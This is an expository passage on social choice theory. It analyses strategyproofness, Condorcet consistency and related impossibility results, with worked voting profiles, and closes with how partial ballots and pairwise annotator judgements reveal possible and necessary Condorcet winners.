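A designer might also accept a rule that lets voters gain slightly by misreporting. If every voter's utilities lie between 0 and 1, a rule is strategyproof up to ε if no misreport raises a voter's expected utility by more than a small number ε, whatever the others report. Allowing small gains doesn't help rules that don't use chance, because a successful misreport changes the winner to an option the voter ranks higher, and she may value the old winner at nearly 0 and the new one at nearly 1. Rules that use chance can meet the property, but a gain that is negligible for one voter may still matter when many voters make similar misreports.

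The incentive ratio, a measure used mostly for markets, is the largest factor by which anyone can multiply her utility through misreporting. A strategyproof rule has a ratio of 1. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, a ratio of at most 1 + ε guarantees that no gain exceeds ε. The reverse doesn't hold, since a rise from 0.01 to 0.05 is small but multiplies utility by five. Adding the same constant to all of a voter's utilities changes the ratio but not her preferences, so the ratio also requires a meaningful zero point, which ranked ballots don't provide.

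Under a strategyproof rule, no voter can gain by lying, whatever ballots the others cast, even very unlikely ones. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* argues that in a large vote it is reasonable to assume each voter has some belief about the others' preferences. A rule is Bayesian incentive compatible if honesty maximises a voter's expected utility when the others are honest and their preferences follow a known probability distribution. This definition does not cover cases where the distribution is wrong or voters disagree about it.

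Azevedo and Budish (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, propose a property that must hold for every distribution that gives each possible report a positive probability. If the others' reports are drawn independently from any one such distribution, reporting honestly must give a participant a result within ε of the best possible once there are enough participants. A 2016 version of the paper uses the property to separate mechanisms that work well in large markets from those that don't. The Boston mechanism for assigning school places lacks the property, and there is evidence that families misreport their preferences under it.

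In elections, however, this property excludes very few voting rules. A family's report affects which school its own child attends, however many other families take part, but all voters share a single winner and one ballot rarely changes it. Even if two candidates are level in expectation, the probability that the other voters split evenly is only about 0.8 per cent with 10,000 of them and 0.08 per cent with a million. The expected gain from misreporting therefore shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows, even under plurality, where voters are often told not to waste their vote on a minor candidate. But a voter who turns out may be thinking about the rare case in which her ballot decides the result, where a misreport is worth as much as it would be in a small committee.

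Nuñez and Pivato (2019), in *Truth-revealing voting rules for large populations*, use chance to strengthen voters' incentive to be honest. For any deterministic rule, they design a random rule that, in a large enough population, gives every voter this incentive and almost always produces the same winner as the original rule. Gibbard's theorem applies to electorates of every size, so this incentive can't hold for all utilities and all possible ballots.

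### Coalitions and the order of strength

These definitions all consider one voter at a time. Each has a version for coalitions, which requires that no group can misreport to every member's benefit. If a rule picks one winner without using chance, and voters may have any strict ranking, then a strategyproof rule also satisfies the coalition version. Under a dictatorship, for example, no group can change the winner without the dictator, who already gets her favourite.

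Random dictatorship lacks this protection. Suppose two voters have the rankings xyz and zyx, and each values her first, second and third choices at 1, 0.6 and 0. Each expects 0.5 if both are honest, but gets 0.6 if both report y as their favourite, because y then wins for certain. A large electorate does not limit what coalitions can do either, because a group that makes up a tenth of the voters is just as powerful among a million as among a hundred.

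| What the definition compares | Properties from strongest to weakest |
|---|---|
| Sets of possible winners | no gain for optimists or pessimists ⇒ Fishburn's version ⇒ Kelly's version |
| Lotteries, using only rankings | stochastic dominance, strong form ⇒ pairwise comparison ⇒ stochastic dominance, weak form |
| Expected utilities between 0 and 1 | strategyproof ⇒ incentive ratio at most 1 + ε ⇒ gain at most ε ⇒ strategyproof in the large ⇒ approximately Bayesian incentive compatible |

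Each arrow means that the property on its left guarantees the one on its right. In the last row, the two arrows after "gain at most ε" hold if ε can be made arbitrarily small by enlarging the electorate. Properties in different rows mostly can't be ranked against each other.

### Arguments for requiring it

Theorists prove the merits of voting rules for sincere profiles, so if voters misreport, a rule may keep its formal guarantee and still elect the wrong option. For example, x is the Condorcet winner of the sincere profile, but if two of the five yxz voters bury x, it is not the Condorcet winner of the reported profile, and minimax elects y.

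Another argument concerns fairness. Finding a profitable misreport takes skill and information about other people's ballots, and Lederer (2025) points out that the resources needed to do this are unevenly distributed. Pathak and Sönmez (2008), whom Azevedo and Budish cite on this point, made the argument about school choice, where an informed family that wins a place by misreporting takes it from another family. The argument is somewhat weaker for elections, because a well-informed voter who gets a better winner for herself also gets one for every uninformed voter who shares her preferences. The harm therefore falls on groups whose members are less informed on the whole.

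Honest reporting also saves voters effort, since they do not have to study polls to decide how to fill in a ballot. Azevedo and Budish add that honest reports give policymakers useful information about what people want.

None of these premises requires full strategyproofness. They require that voters usually report honestly and that ordinary voters lose little by doing so, which a rule can achieve even if a voter with perfect information could sometimes gain by misreporting. In a supporting case that Azevedo and Budish describe, the Wharton business school replaced its course allocation system because students could easily manipulate it, and administrators were not worried that the new system was strategyproof only in the large. However, each student receives her own set of courses, so the case offers little guidance on how much manipulation to accept when everyone shares one winner.

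### Arguments against requiring it

"In Praise of Manipulation" (Dowding and van Hees, 2008) argues that democrats should not worry about manipulation. It rejects the objections that manipulation is insincere and that it makes decisions less transparent. The eleven-voter profile gives this view some support, because under plurality the four zxy voters can elect the Condorcet winner by ranking x first. These voters misreport their preferences, but in doing so they accept a compromise, which people often praise in a legislature.

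Their defence has less force for voters who bury a strong rival. The two yxz voters who move x below z claim to prefer z, the option they like least, to x, and they replace the Condorcet winner with an option that a majority likes less. Whether manipulation is harmful therefore depends on the rule as well as on voters' motives. The defence also does little to weaken the fairness argument, since even a helpful misreport requires knowing which candidates have a chance.

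Critics can also point to the drawbacks of full strategyproofness. Random dictatorship never elects an option that nobody ranks first, even if it is everyone's second choice. In the earlier profile of axbc, bxca and cxab, the Condorcet winner x therefore has no chance of winning. And if one voter in a hundred ranks an option first and the other ninety-nine rank it last, that option still wins 1 per cent of the time.

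The two voters who both preferred y for certain to an even chance of x or z illustrate a general problem. Gibbard proved that, with at least three options, a strategyproof rule that never misses such an improvement for everyone must be an outright dictatorship. He called the mixtures that his main theorem allows "grossly defective" as ways of making community decisions. This seems right for electing a government every few years, but less clearly so for a group that makes many small decisions, because random dictatorship would give each faction its way about as often as its share of first choices.

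### Careless and malicious voters

A strategic voter misreports her true ranking only to get an outcome she prefers. Lederer's thesis cites Mellon's estimate that at least 10 per cent of voters in Britain's 2019 general election voted for a party they thought had a better chance of winning than their favourite. A strategyproof rule removes the motive for this kind of misreport.

Resistance to strategy helps much less with careless voters, who misread the ballot or rank options in the order printed. Voting honestly may serve them best, but they aren't looking for the best way to vote. Even attentive voters have to know that honesty is in their interest. Azevedo and Budish report that Wharton uses several slides in its training to persuade students that they should report their true preferences.

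A malicious voter wants an outcome that is bad for the others. If she wants the worst option to win, that option is her sincere first choice, and a strategyproof rule gives her no reason to hide it. Suppose ten voters rank w last and a malicious voter ranks it first. Random dictatorship elects w with probability 1/11, while minimax never elects it, because w loses every pairwise comparison by 10 to 1.

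## Where the two properties conflict and where they coincide

A Condorcet-consistent rule can elect any option and, with three or more voters, has no dictator. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem therefore implies that no such rule is strategyproof if it always picks one winner from three or more options. A direct proof needs only three voters and also shows who gains from misreporting their preferences and how.

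### A conflict among three voters

Suppose three voters report the rankings bca, abc and cab. These ballots form a majority cycle, so the Condorcet criterion leaves the winner open, but a single-winner rule must still choose one. Suppose it chooses b, and voter 1's sincere ranking is bac. In the sincere profile, voters 2 and 3 prefer a to b, and voters 1 and 2 prefer a to c, so a is the Condorcet winner. A Condorcet-consistent rule would therefore have elected a if voter 1 had been honest, but by reporting bca she gets b, her favourite.

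Picking a different option from the cycle doesn't help, because some other voter could then have gained in the same way.

| Option the rule picks in the cycle | Voter who may have misreported | Her sincere ranking | Condorcet winner of the sincere profile | Her report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1 | bac | a | bca |
| a | 2 | acb | c | abc |
| c | 3 | cba | b | cab |

In every row the voter keeps her favourite first and buries the Condorcet winner, moving it from second place to last.

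The proof extends to more voters and more options. Adding pairs of voters with opposite rankings, such as abc and cba, leaves every margin unchanged, so the proof holds for any odd number of voters from three up. Extra options can go at the bottom of the three ballots. If the rule then picks one of these, say d, let voter 1's sincere ranking be dbac. Option a is again the Condorcet winner, but voter 1 can get d, her first choice, by reporting bcad.

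Settling the cycle by lottery doesn't remove the conflict either. Suppose each voter values her first, second and third choices at 1, u and 0, and the rule returns some lottery when the ballots are bca, abc and cab. Each of the three voters in the table would get her second choice, worth u, by being honest. Their sincere rankings put each option first once, second once and third once, so their expected utilities from the lottery add up to 1 + u whatever the probabilities are. Honesty gives them 3u in total, which is less than 1 + u if u is below one half, so at least one of the three gains by burying.

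If u is above one half, the problem arises when the voters' sincere ballots form the cycle. Lederer proves this case in his thesis. Each of the three voters can secure u by moving her second choice to the top of her ballot, which makes it the Condorcet winner. Their expected utilities from the lottery still add up to 1 + u, which is now less than 3u, so at least one of them gains by compromising. Both arguments fail only when the voters value their second choice at exactly one half.

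### When every profile has a Condorcet winner

All of these manipulations either start from a cycle or create one. If neither the sincere nor the reported profile can contain a cycle, electing the Condorcet winner is strategyproof. Suppose x is the Condorcet winner and a voter prefers y to x. Her honest ballot already counts for y against x, and y still loses. A misreport can't give y another vote against x, so it can only replace x with an option she likes less.

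The same reasoning applies to groups. If a group's misreports replace x with y as the Condorcet winner, at least one member who sincerely preferred x to y must have reported the opposite, and she is worse off. In the eleven-voter profile (five yxz, four zxy, two xyz), the five voters who prefer y to x can't make y win, because their votes are already counted for y in its 6-to-5 loss to x.

Electing the Condorcet winner is also nearly the only good strategyproof rule for these profiles. Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly proved in 2003 that if the number of voters is odd, every other strategyproof rule without chance on the Condorcet domain is either a dictatorship or imposing, meaning that some option can never win. Brandt, Lederer and Tausch extend this theorem to rules with chance in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (2023). They prove that a rule on the Condorcet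 domain is strategyproof and non-imposing exactly when it is a mixture of dictatorships and the rule that elects the Condorcet winner. Here, non-imposing means that each option wins for certain in some profile. For example, a rule could elect the Condorcet winner if a coin lands heads and use random dictatorship if it lands tails. In the eleven-voter profile, x would then win with probability 13/22, y with 5/22 and z with 4/22.

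On larger domains, a strategyproof mixture can't include the Condorcet part. Suppose a mixture puts weight 0.4 on electing the Condorcet winner and 0.2 on each of three voters' first choices, and the domain also includes the cycle in which voters 1, 2 and 3 report bca, abc and cab. If voter 1 swaps b and c, c becomes the Condorcet winner, and a gets only the 0.2 from voter 2, who ranks it first. Under a strategyproof rule, swapping two neighbouring options on a ballot can't change the probability of a third, so a must also have had probability 0.2 in the cycle. By the same argument, b and c each have probability 0.2 in the cycle. The probabilities then add up to 0.6 instead of 1. The contradiction disappears only if the Condorcet part has no weight, which leaves a random dictatorship (possibly with unequal chances for different voters).

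This argument assumes that the domain is connected. Roughly, it must be possible to get from any profile to any other by swapping neighbouring options on one ballot at a time without leaving the domain. If each voter's ballot has the same options above x in the first profile as in the last, none of the swaps may move x. Brandt and colleagues show that adding one suitable profile to the Condorcet domain, such as the three-voter cycle, can leave only random dictatorships. However, if the added profile differs from every profile in the Condorcet domain on at least two ballots, the rule can return anything there, because no single voter can reach that profile by misreporting.

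With an even number of voters, the Condorcet domain isn't connected. Majority margins are then even, so the Condorcet winner leads every rival by at least 2, and no single voter can make another option the Condorcet winner by changing their ranking. This permits some strange rules. With four voters and three options, a rule could give each option a probability of 1/3 for every voter who ranks it first, then subtract 1/3 from the Condorcet winner's probability. The probabilities add up to 1, and none is negative because, with three options, at least one voter always ranks the Condorcet winner first. The rule is strategyproof on the domain because no single voter can shift the penalty to another option, although few people would want to penalise the majority's choice. Brandt and colleagues recover their results for even electorates by using a fixed ranking to break majority ties and extending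 the domain to every profile that then has a Condorcet winner.

The result is simpler when rules must also resist manipulation by groups of voters. On the Condorcet domain, only dictatorships and the rule that elects the Condorcet winner are then both group-strategyproof and non-imposing, whether the number of voters is odd or even. Mixtures of these rules fail, as random dictatorship does, because voters with different favourites may all prefer a shared second choice to a lottery between their favourites.

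The economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin derive majority rule differently in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule* (2020). They restrict the rankings that voters may have and require that the rule treats voters alike and options alike, respects unanimous preferences, almost always picks a single winner, resists misreports by groups, and keeps the same winner if a losing option drops out. If any rule meets all these conditions for a given set of rankings, majority rule is the only one that does. The result seems to depend largely on the condition about losing options. With two options, strategyproofness and equal treatment already lead to majority rule (ties aside), so Grofman's argument about removing losing options applies.

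Restricting rankings is more practical than restricting profiles because officials can check each ballot separately. They can't keep an election inside the Condorcet domain this way, since whether a ballot produces a cycle depends on the other ballots. A rule for real elections must therefore specify an outcome when there is a cycle, and voters may try to create a cycle to get that outcome.

### Misreports that create a cycle

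*Preserving Condorcet Winners under Strategic Manipulation* (Botan and Endriss, 2021) defines a robust Condorcet extension as a Condorcet-consistent rule that no single voter can manipulate when the sincere profile has a Condorcet winner. This must hold whatever profile the voter's misreport produces, including one with a cycle. The property is weaker than strategyproofness because it permits manipulation when the sincere profile has no Condorcet winner. Even so, the three-voter proof shows that no single-winner rule has it when the number of voters is odd and there are at least three options.

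The Copeland rule, which elects the options that win the most majority comparisons, is open to manipulation even though it allows ties. Botan and Endriss give an example with three voters whose rankings are cabde, acedb and edbac. Option a is the Condorcet winner, and c loses only to a. If the first voter, who prefers c, reports cbdae instead, a also loses to b and d, and c wins alone.

| Option | Majority wins if voter 1 is honest | Majority wins if she reports cbdae |
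|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 2 |
| b | 0 | 1 |
| c | 3 | 3 |
| d | 1 | 2 |
| e | 2 | 2 |

Her report gives b and d wins over a, so a falls behind c and c wins alone, though she hasn't improved c's own results. The example needs five options because, with three or four and no majority ties, Copeland never has a sole winner unless there is a Condorcet winner. With four options, there are six wins in total. Without a Condorcet winner, no option has three wins, so a sole winner would have at most two and the others at most one each, which adds up to at most five.

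Botan and Endriss generalize this result to rules that treat the options alike and use only the majority graph, the record of which option beats which. They assume an odd number of voters, so no two options can tie head-to-head. If such a rule ever names a sole winner in a profile without a Condorcet winner, it is not a robust Condorcet extension, however voters compare sets of tied options.

The proof constructs a voter like the first one in the Copeland example. Suppose the rule elects x alone for a majority graph in which some option y beats x. Since y isn't a Condorcet winner, at least one other option beats it. By McGarvey's theorem, some electorate produces the same graph, except that y ties with the options that used to beat it. Now add one voter whose sincere ranking is x first, y second and the rest below. Her honest ballot breaks all those ties in y's favour, so y becomes the Condorcet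 winner and the rule must elect it. If she moves y to the bottom instead, the ties break against y, the original graph returns, and the rule elects x. Both outcomes have a single winner, so the argument doesn't depend on how she evaluates ties among winners.

The theorem applies to Copeland's rule and to Slater's rule, which finds the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise majority results. Botan and Endriss add that it extends to Kemeny's rule, even though that rule also uses the sizes of the margins.

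With complete rankings, minimax is a robust Condorcet extension when the number of voters is even, but not always when it is odd. With an even number, a Condorcet winner x leads every rival by at least 2. One ballot can change a margin by at most 2, so x still has no defeats after any single misreport. Every option that the voter prefers to x still loses to it by at least 2, so minimax either elects x or breaks a tie between x and options that the voter likes less. With an odd number, a misreport can give x a defeat by 1. An option that the voter prefers may also have lost by only 1, and the tie-break may then favour it.

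This protection for even electorates covers only one voter at a time. If another voter with the ranking xyz joins the eleven, x beats y by 7 to 5 and z by 8 to 4. Four of the five yxz voters, acting together, can still elect y under minimax by moving x to the bottom of their ballots.

### Ties among several winners

Some rules choose a single winner only when there is a Condorcet winner. The simplest returns the Smith set, the smallest set whose members all beat every option outside it. Suppose x is the Condorcet winner and one voter's misreport makes x lose to another option, w. She must like w less than x, since her honest ballot already counted against x in its comparisons with the options she prefers to it. If x is still in the Smith set, w must be in it too, because w beats x. If x is no longer in the set, every option in the set beats x, and she likes all of them less than x. Either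 way, the set now contains an option she likes less than x.

She gains nothing if she judges a set by its worst member. Botan and Endriss prove the same for a broader group of preferences, which they call pessimistic. A voter with such preferences favours one set over another only if the second contains an option worse than everything in the first. They show that any Condorcet-consistent, Kelly-strategyproof rule is a robust Condorcet extension for these voters. The Smith set rule is one such rule. *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions* (Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer, 2021) lists three others for strict rankings, all based on majority comparisons: the uncovered set, the minimal covering set and the essential set.

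A rule can also protect Condorcet winners from pessimistic voters without being strategyproof in Kelly's sense. One example is the minimal extending set, which is more complicated than the Smith set and often returns fewer winners. Botan and Endriss prove that any Condorcet-consistent rule whose winners always include those of the minimal extending set gives the same protection. The more decisive rules in the literature, such as Copeland, do not protect Condorcet winners from these voters.

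No rule based on the majority graph protects Condorcet winners from every kind of voter. In the first row of the three-voter table, the majority graph of the reported profile is a cycle. All three options have the same position in it, so a rule that treats options alike must return all of them. Voter 1, whose sincere ranking is bac, therefore chooses between a for certain and a three-way tie. A pessimist prefers a, but a voter who likes b much more than a may prefer the tie, as in the calculation with u below one half.

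These results for sets also depend on strict rankings. Brandt and colleagues report that when voters may rank options as equal, no Condorcet-consistent rule is strategyproof, even in Kelly's sense. They also prove that every non-imposing rule that is strategyproof in this sense sometimes elects a Condorcet loser, an option that loses every majority comparison.

Lederer's thesis offers a general explanation. The more often a rule returns a sole winner, the more it resembles the single-winner rules that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers. At the other extreme, a rule that always returns every option is strategyproof but useless. In political elections, where a Condorcet winner nearly always exists, a rule that returns several winners only in cycles would seldom need its tie-break. But a voter who expects the tie-break to go her way has the same motive to create a cycle as under a single-winner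 rule.

### Maximal lotteries

If the final choice will involve chance anyway, a rule can choose the probabilities more carefully than by an even draw. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over options that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin. The expected margin between two distributions is the average majority margin between an option drawn from one and an option drawn independently from the other. If there is a Condorcet winner, it has a positive margin against every other option, so the maximal lottery elects it with certainty.

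In a cycle of three options, the maximal lottery gives each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose two of the five yxz voters in the eleven-voter profile bury x. Then x beats y by 1, y beats z by 3 and z beats x by 1, so x wins with probability 3/5 and y and z with 1/5 each. Burying x gives the two voters a chance of their favourite, y, but an equal chance of z, the option they like least. In the same profile, minimax leaves x and y tied and elects y if the tie-break favours it.

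Botan and Endriss report that Lê Nguyên Hoang (2017) proved that the version of maximal lotteries that uses only the majority graph is strategyproof in profiles with a Condorcet winner. Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt and Christian Stricker (2018) extended the result to all maximal lotteries. Which manipulations this rules out depends on how voters compare lotteries. Strategyproofness is fairly easy to prove for pairwise comparison.

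Let x be the Condorcet winner, and suppose one voter misreports her preferences. The options she prefers to x still lose to it by at least 1. Her misreport may make options she likes less than x beat it, but by at most 1. A maximal lottery can't lose to x on average, so she must be at least as likely to get an option she likes less than x as one she prefers to it.

A voter who maximises expected utility can still gain, because the three-voter argument applies to every possible lottery. If voter 1's sincere ranking is bac and she reports bca, each option wins with probability one third. She prefers this to a certain win for a if she values c at zero and a at less than half as much as b. Groups can achieve much more. If all five yxz voters bury x, then z beats x by 7, and y wins with probability 7/11, x with 3/11 and z with 1/11. Even under pairwise comparison, all five clearly gain over electing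 x.

### Options on a line

The conflict disappears if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie on a line and each voter likes options less the further they lie from her favourite on either side. Tax rates are a typical example. A voter whose ideal rate is 20 per cent should prefer 25 to 30 and 15 to 10, but she may rank 15 and 25 either way.

The eleven voters have single-peaked preferences on the line y, x, z because nobody ranks x, the middle option, last. With three options, that is the only requirement. Their first choices, from left to right, are five for y, two for x and four for z. The sixth is x, so x is the median first choice, and it is also the Condorcet winner.

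With an odd number of voters, the median first choice is always the Condorcet winner. The median voter prefers it to any option on its left. Voters whose favourites lie further right do too, because the left option is further from them in the same direction. Together these voters are a majority, and the same argument works for options to the right. A rule that elects the median therefore finds the Condorcet winner from first choices alone. Plurality also uses only first choices, but it elects y in this profile because it does not take into account where the options lie.

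The median rule is strategyproof when voters have single-peaked preferences. A voter whose favourite lies to the left of the median would like to move the median left, but her ballot already counts on that side. Reporting a position further left would leave the median unchanged, and reporting one to the right of the median could only move it further from her favourite. With an even number of voters there may be two middle positions, and a rule that always picks the left one is still strategyproof.

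Burying is impossible here because it requires the ballot yzx, which ranks the middle option last. If voters submit full rankings and everyone agrees on the order of the options along the line, officials can reject this ballot without looking at any others. A rule that asks only for first choices doesn't need this check, because voters can't submit a ranking.

When preferences are single-peaked, though, electing the Condorcet winner is not the only strategyproof rule. Always electing the leftmost first choice is strategyproof too, since a voter can pull the result left but never push it right past anyone else's favourite. In the eleven-voter profile this rule elects y, and would do so even if only one voter ranked y first. Random dictatorship also remains strategyproof. Voters have fewer possible motives to misreport on this smaller domain, so more rules are strategyproof than on the full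 Condorcet domain, where few are besides electing the Condorcet winner and dictatorships. A designer who uses the median therefore needs a reason other than strategyproofness to want the majority's choice.

These results also depend on voters' preferences fitting the assumed order of the options along the line. If two of the five voters who rank y first sincerely rank the options yzx, the median rule still elects x, although z now beats x by 6 to 5. Those two voters can then gain together by reporting z as their favourite, which makes z the median, the sixth of the eleven first choices. There is little doubt about the order of tax rates, but candidates usually differ in more than one way, and voters may disagree about who is in the middle.

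### Rules that return a ranking

Some groups need a ranking of all the options. A hiring committee, for example, may want one in case its first choice declines. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) examines whether strategyproofness is easier to achieve when the output is a full ranking.

He measures how far the result is from a voter's ranking by counting the pairs on which the two disagree (the Kemeny distance). A rule is strategyproof if no voter can get a result closer to her sincere ranking by misreporting. He replaces the Condorcet criterion with majority-consistency, which requires that if the majority verdicts on all pairs form a single ranking, the rule returns that ranking.

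With three options the two properties are compatible, because Kemeny's rule has both if it breaks ties suitably. The three-voter example shows why burying no longer helps. If voter 1 honestly reports bac, the majority ranking is abc, which disagrees with hers only about a and b. If she reports bca, three rankings tie under Kemeny's rule, and the best of them for her is bca. That outcome puts her favourite first, which would be a gain if she cared only about first place, but it also puts c above a, so it still disagrees with her true ranking on one pair.

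With four or more options, the two properties conflict again. Lederer proves by hand that no strategyproof rule is majority-consistent for nine or more voters, though this proof does not cover 10, 12, 14 or 16 voters. With exactly four options, a computer proof covers every number of voters from three upwards. The written proof uses two nine-voter profiles that differ only in whether voter 3 reports dbac or dbca. The majority verdicts do not form a ranking in either profile, but changing one ballot slightly often produces a profile in which they do. The results in those neighbouring profiles limit what a strategyproof rule can return in the original two, leaving only adcb for the first and only dcba for the second. If voter 3's sincere ranking is dbac, reporting it honestly gives a result that disagrees with it on three pairs, while reporting dbca reduces this to two.

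Giving up the majority principle wouldn't solve the problem. Lederer's main theorem requires only that a rule treat voters alike and rank x above y whenever every voter does. No strategyproof rule meets these conditions with five or more options and an even number of voters, or with four options and a number of voters divisible by four. Lederer proved the basic cases with a computer search that showed no such rule exists. For five options and two voters, the logical formula used in the search has 227,880 variables and more than 59 million clauses. A written proof of this case takes over 20 pages, so he also verified the theorem with Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

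The restriction on the number of voters is necessary in some cases, since some rules meet all the conditions when there are four options and three or five voters. For larger odd electorates, Lederer has a result only under a stronger condition, that the rule must rank x above y if all but one voter do. This condition is mild in a large vote, and he notes that all common rules meet it when there are enough voters relative to options.

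Kemeny's rule partly resists strategy even with four or more options. Walter Bossert and Yves Sprumont proved in 2014 that a voter can't misreport her ranking to get a result that lies between her sincere ranking and the result of reporting honestly, so if she gains agreement on some pairs, she loses it on others. In one of Lederer's examples, five voters have the rankings abcd, cdab, dbac, bcda and adcb, and Kemeny's rule returns dabc. If the fourth voter reports cbda, the result becomes cdab. It now agrees with her that c beats both d and a, but no longer that b, her favourite, beats c. The Kemeny distance counts this as a gain because it weights every pair equally.

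Lederer also calculates the incentive ratios of several rules. He defines a voter's utility as the number of pairs of options on which the result agrees with her, which is at most m(m − 1)/2 for m options.

| Rule | Incentive ratio with m ≥ 4 options | Five options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda, plurality and other rules that give points for positions | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded |
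| Kemeny's rule | between m(m − 1)/2 − m and m(m − 1)/2 | 5 to 10 | 35 to 45 |
| Squared Kemeny, which minimises the sum of squared distances | m(m − 1)/2 | 10 | 45 |
| Minimal Compromise | m − 2 | 3 | 8 |

A high ratio doesn't always mean a large gain. Rules that give points for positions have an unbounded ratio because a voter who disagrees with the result on every pair can sometimes gain. With m options, such a voter can gain agreement on at most m − 2 pairs under plurality. Under Borda, she can go from agreeing on none to agreeing on about m²/4, or roughly 25 of the 45 pairs with ten options. Kemeny's rule also has a high ratio, but such a voter can never gain under it.

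The Minimal Compromise rule orders options by the worst place that any voter gives them. No other rule that respects unanimity and scores options by how often they appear in each place has a lower ratio. But the rule gives each voter something close to a veto. An option that 99 of 100 voters rank first and one ranks last is the Condorcet winner, yet it finishes below every option that nobody ranks last. In a large electorate, almost every option will probably have someone who ranks it last, so the tie-break would decide most of the order.

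## What partial ballots reveal about the Condorcet winner

Electing the Condorcet winner can conflict with strategyproofness even when every voter ranks every option. If voters leave some pairs uncompared, the ballots also may not show which option is the Condorcet winner, even if everything on them is true. The best way to count such ballots depends on why the comparisons are missing.

### Why a comparison is missing

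Konczak and Lang (2005), in *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences*, distinguish two kinds of incompleteness. A voter may have a complete ranking but the people counting the votes know only part of it, or she may refuse to compare some options. They may know only part because nobody asked her for the rest, as when a new option enters after she has voted, or because she ranked only her favourites. Lang, Pini and colleagues (2011), in *Winner determination in voting trees with incomplete preferences and weighted votes*, add that voters may want to keep some preferences private or may have too many options to compare.

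If nobody asked a voter about a pair, her missing answer should count as no vote, since it gives no information about her preference. If she ranked some options and stopped, the usual election convention places the unranked options below the ranked ones, tied with each other. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* favours this convention because it uses exactly the information voters provide. If she considered two options and could not say which was better, perhaps because one response was more accurate and the other kinder, she has no hidden ranking to recover, so a tie describes her view better.

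When a voter doesn't state a preference between two options, counting her silence as a tie gives each option half a vote. This leaves the margin between them unchanged but changes their shares of the vote. Suppose that, of 100 annotators, 8 prefer the first of two responses, 2 prefer the second, and 90 state no preference. If the 90 never saw the pair, the best estimate of the first response's support is 80 per cent. If they saw both responses and found neither better, its support is 53 per cent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these shares correspond to reward differences of 1.39 and 0.12. The first response wins in both cases, so the distinction doesn't affect which option is the Condorcet winner.

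Other conventions do affect it. Suppose that, of the eleven voters, the five with preference yxz write only y on their ballots, while four still report zxy and two still report xyz.

| How officials read the five ballots | x against y | x against z | y against z | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the voters' full sincere ranking, yxz | 6–5 | 7–4 | 7–4 | x |
| As y above x and z, with x and z uncompared | 6–5 | 2–4 | 7–4 | none |
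| As no information about x or z | 6–0 | 2–4 | 2–4 | z |

The usual election convention produces a majority cycle. Minimax then elects y, the favourite of the five voters who left the blanks, so voters may also have a tactical reason to truncate. Ignoring every comparison with an unranked option makes z the Condorcet winner. This would be appropriate if the five voted before x and z entered the race, but a mistake if they saw all three options and chose y.

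### Possible and necessary Condorcet winners

An analyst can ask which results hold however the gaps in partial ballots are filled. A completion turns each partial ballot into a full ranking that agrees with everything the voter reported. Konczak and Lang call an option a possible Condorcet winner if it is the Condorcet winner in at least one completion, and a necessary Condorcet winner if this holds in every completion.

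Checking every completion is rarely practical. The five ballots that name only y have 2⁵, or 32, completions together. But a New Yorker who ranked five of the eleven candidates in the 2025 mayoral primary left six unranked, and those six can be ordered in 720 ways. A hundred such ballots have 720¹⁰⁰ completions, a number with 286 digits.

Konczak and Lang's test avoids this. Let n be the number of voters, and let s(x, y) be the number whose ballots place x above y, either directly or by implication (a voter who places a above b and b above c also places a above c). In the worst case for x, every other voter prefers y, and in the best case everyone who has not placed y above x prefers x. The margin of x over y therefore lies between

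2s(x, y) − n and n − 2s(y, x).

Option x is a necessary Condorcet winner if, for each rival, more than half of all voters report preferring x to that rival. It is a possible Condorcet winner unless at least half of all voters report preferring the same rival to x.

The test can treat each rival separately because ranking x as high on each ballot as the voter's report allows gives x its highest margin against every rival at once. Ranking x as low as possible gives x its lowest margins against all of them. With m options, the test takes polynomial time, roughly proportional to n × m². This is manageable even for large elections, whereas the number of completions grows exponentially with the number of partial ballots.

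For the eleven voters, with five ballots naming only y, the test gives these ranges.

| Comparison | Reported for the first option | Reported for the second | Left open | Margin of the first over the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x against y | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| x against z | 2 | 4 | 5 | −7 to 3 |
| y against z | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

In every completion, x beats y and y beats z, so x is the only possible Condorcet winner. It isn't a necessary one, because it beats z only if at least four of the five voters prefer it to z. All five do in the sincere profile, but their ballots don't show this.

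The same test is more conclusive for the 2022 Alaska election. Half of the 188,582 voters is 94,291. By Graham-Squire and McCune's counts, 101,217 voters ranked Begich above Palin, so Palin is not a possible Condorcet winner. In Peltola's comparisons with Begich and with Palin, neither candidate was ranked higher by half of the voters, so Begich and Peltola are both possible Condorcet winners and neither is a necessary one. For Peltola to beat Begich, at least 14,841 of the 21,272 voters who ranked only Palin, or about 70 per cent, would have to prefer her to him. It seems unlikely that so many of Palin's supporters preferred the Democrat to the other Republican, but their ballots don't establish this.

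This shortcut doesn't extend to every rule. Konczak and Lang proposed a similar one for Borda, under which an option is a possible winner if its highest possible score is at least as great as each rival's lowest possible score. Suppose three voters rank x last, two rank x first, and none of them compares y with z. Then x has 4 points, and y and z each have a lowest possible score of 3, so x passes the test. But y and z always have 11 points between them, so one of them must have at least 6 and x can't win. The Condorcet test avoids this problem because it depends only on x's own comparisons. Lang and colleagues report later proofs that finding possible winners is computationally hard for most common rules when the number of options is unlimited.

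With annotators, the test often rules out no responses. If 100 annotators each compare one pair from ten responses, the 45 pairs receive about two judgements each. No response can have half of the annotators recorded against it in any comparison, so all ten remain possible Condorcet winners. Developers can rule out responses only by collecting more judgements or by assuming that the missing judgements resemble the recorded ones.

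### What pooled comparisons leave out

Even complete data on every pair don't determine the share of voters who rank each candidate first, so random dictatorship needs more than pooled comparisons. Suppose half the voters rank abc and half rank cba. Every comparison is tied, as it would be if half ranked bac and half ranked cab. Condorcet winners, minimax, Borda and maximal lotteries depend only on the margins, so they give the same result for both profiles. Random dictatorship elects a or c with equal chances in the first profile, and b or c with equal chances in the second.

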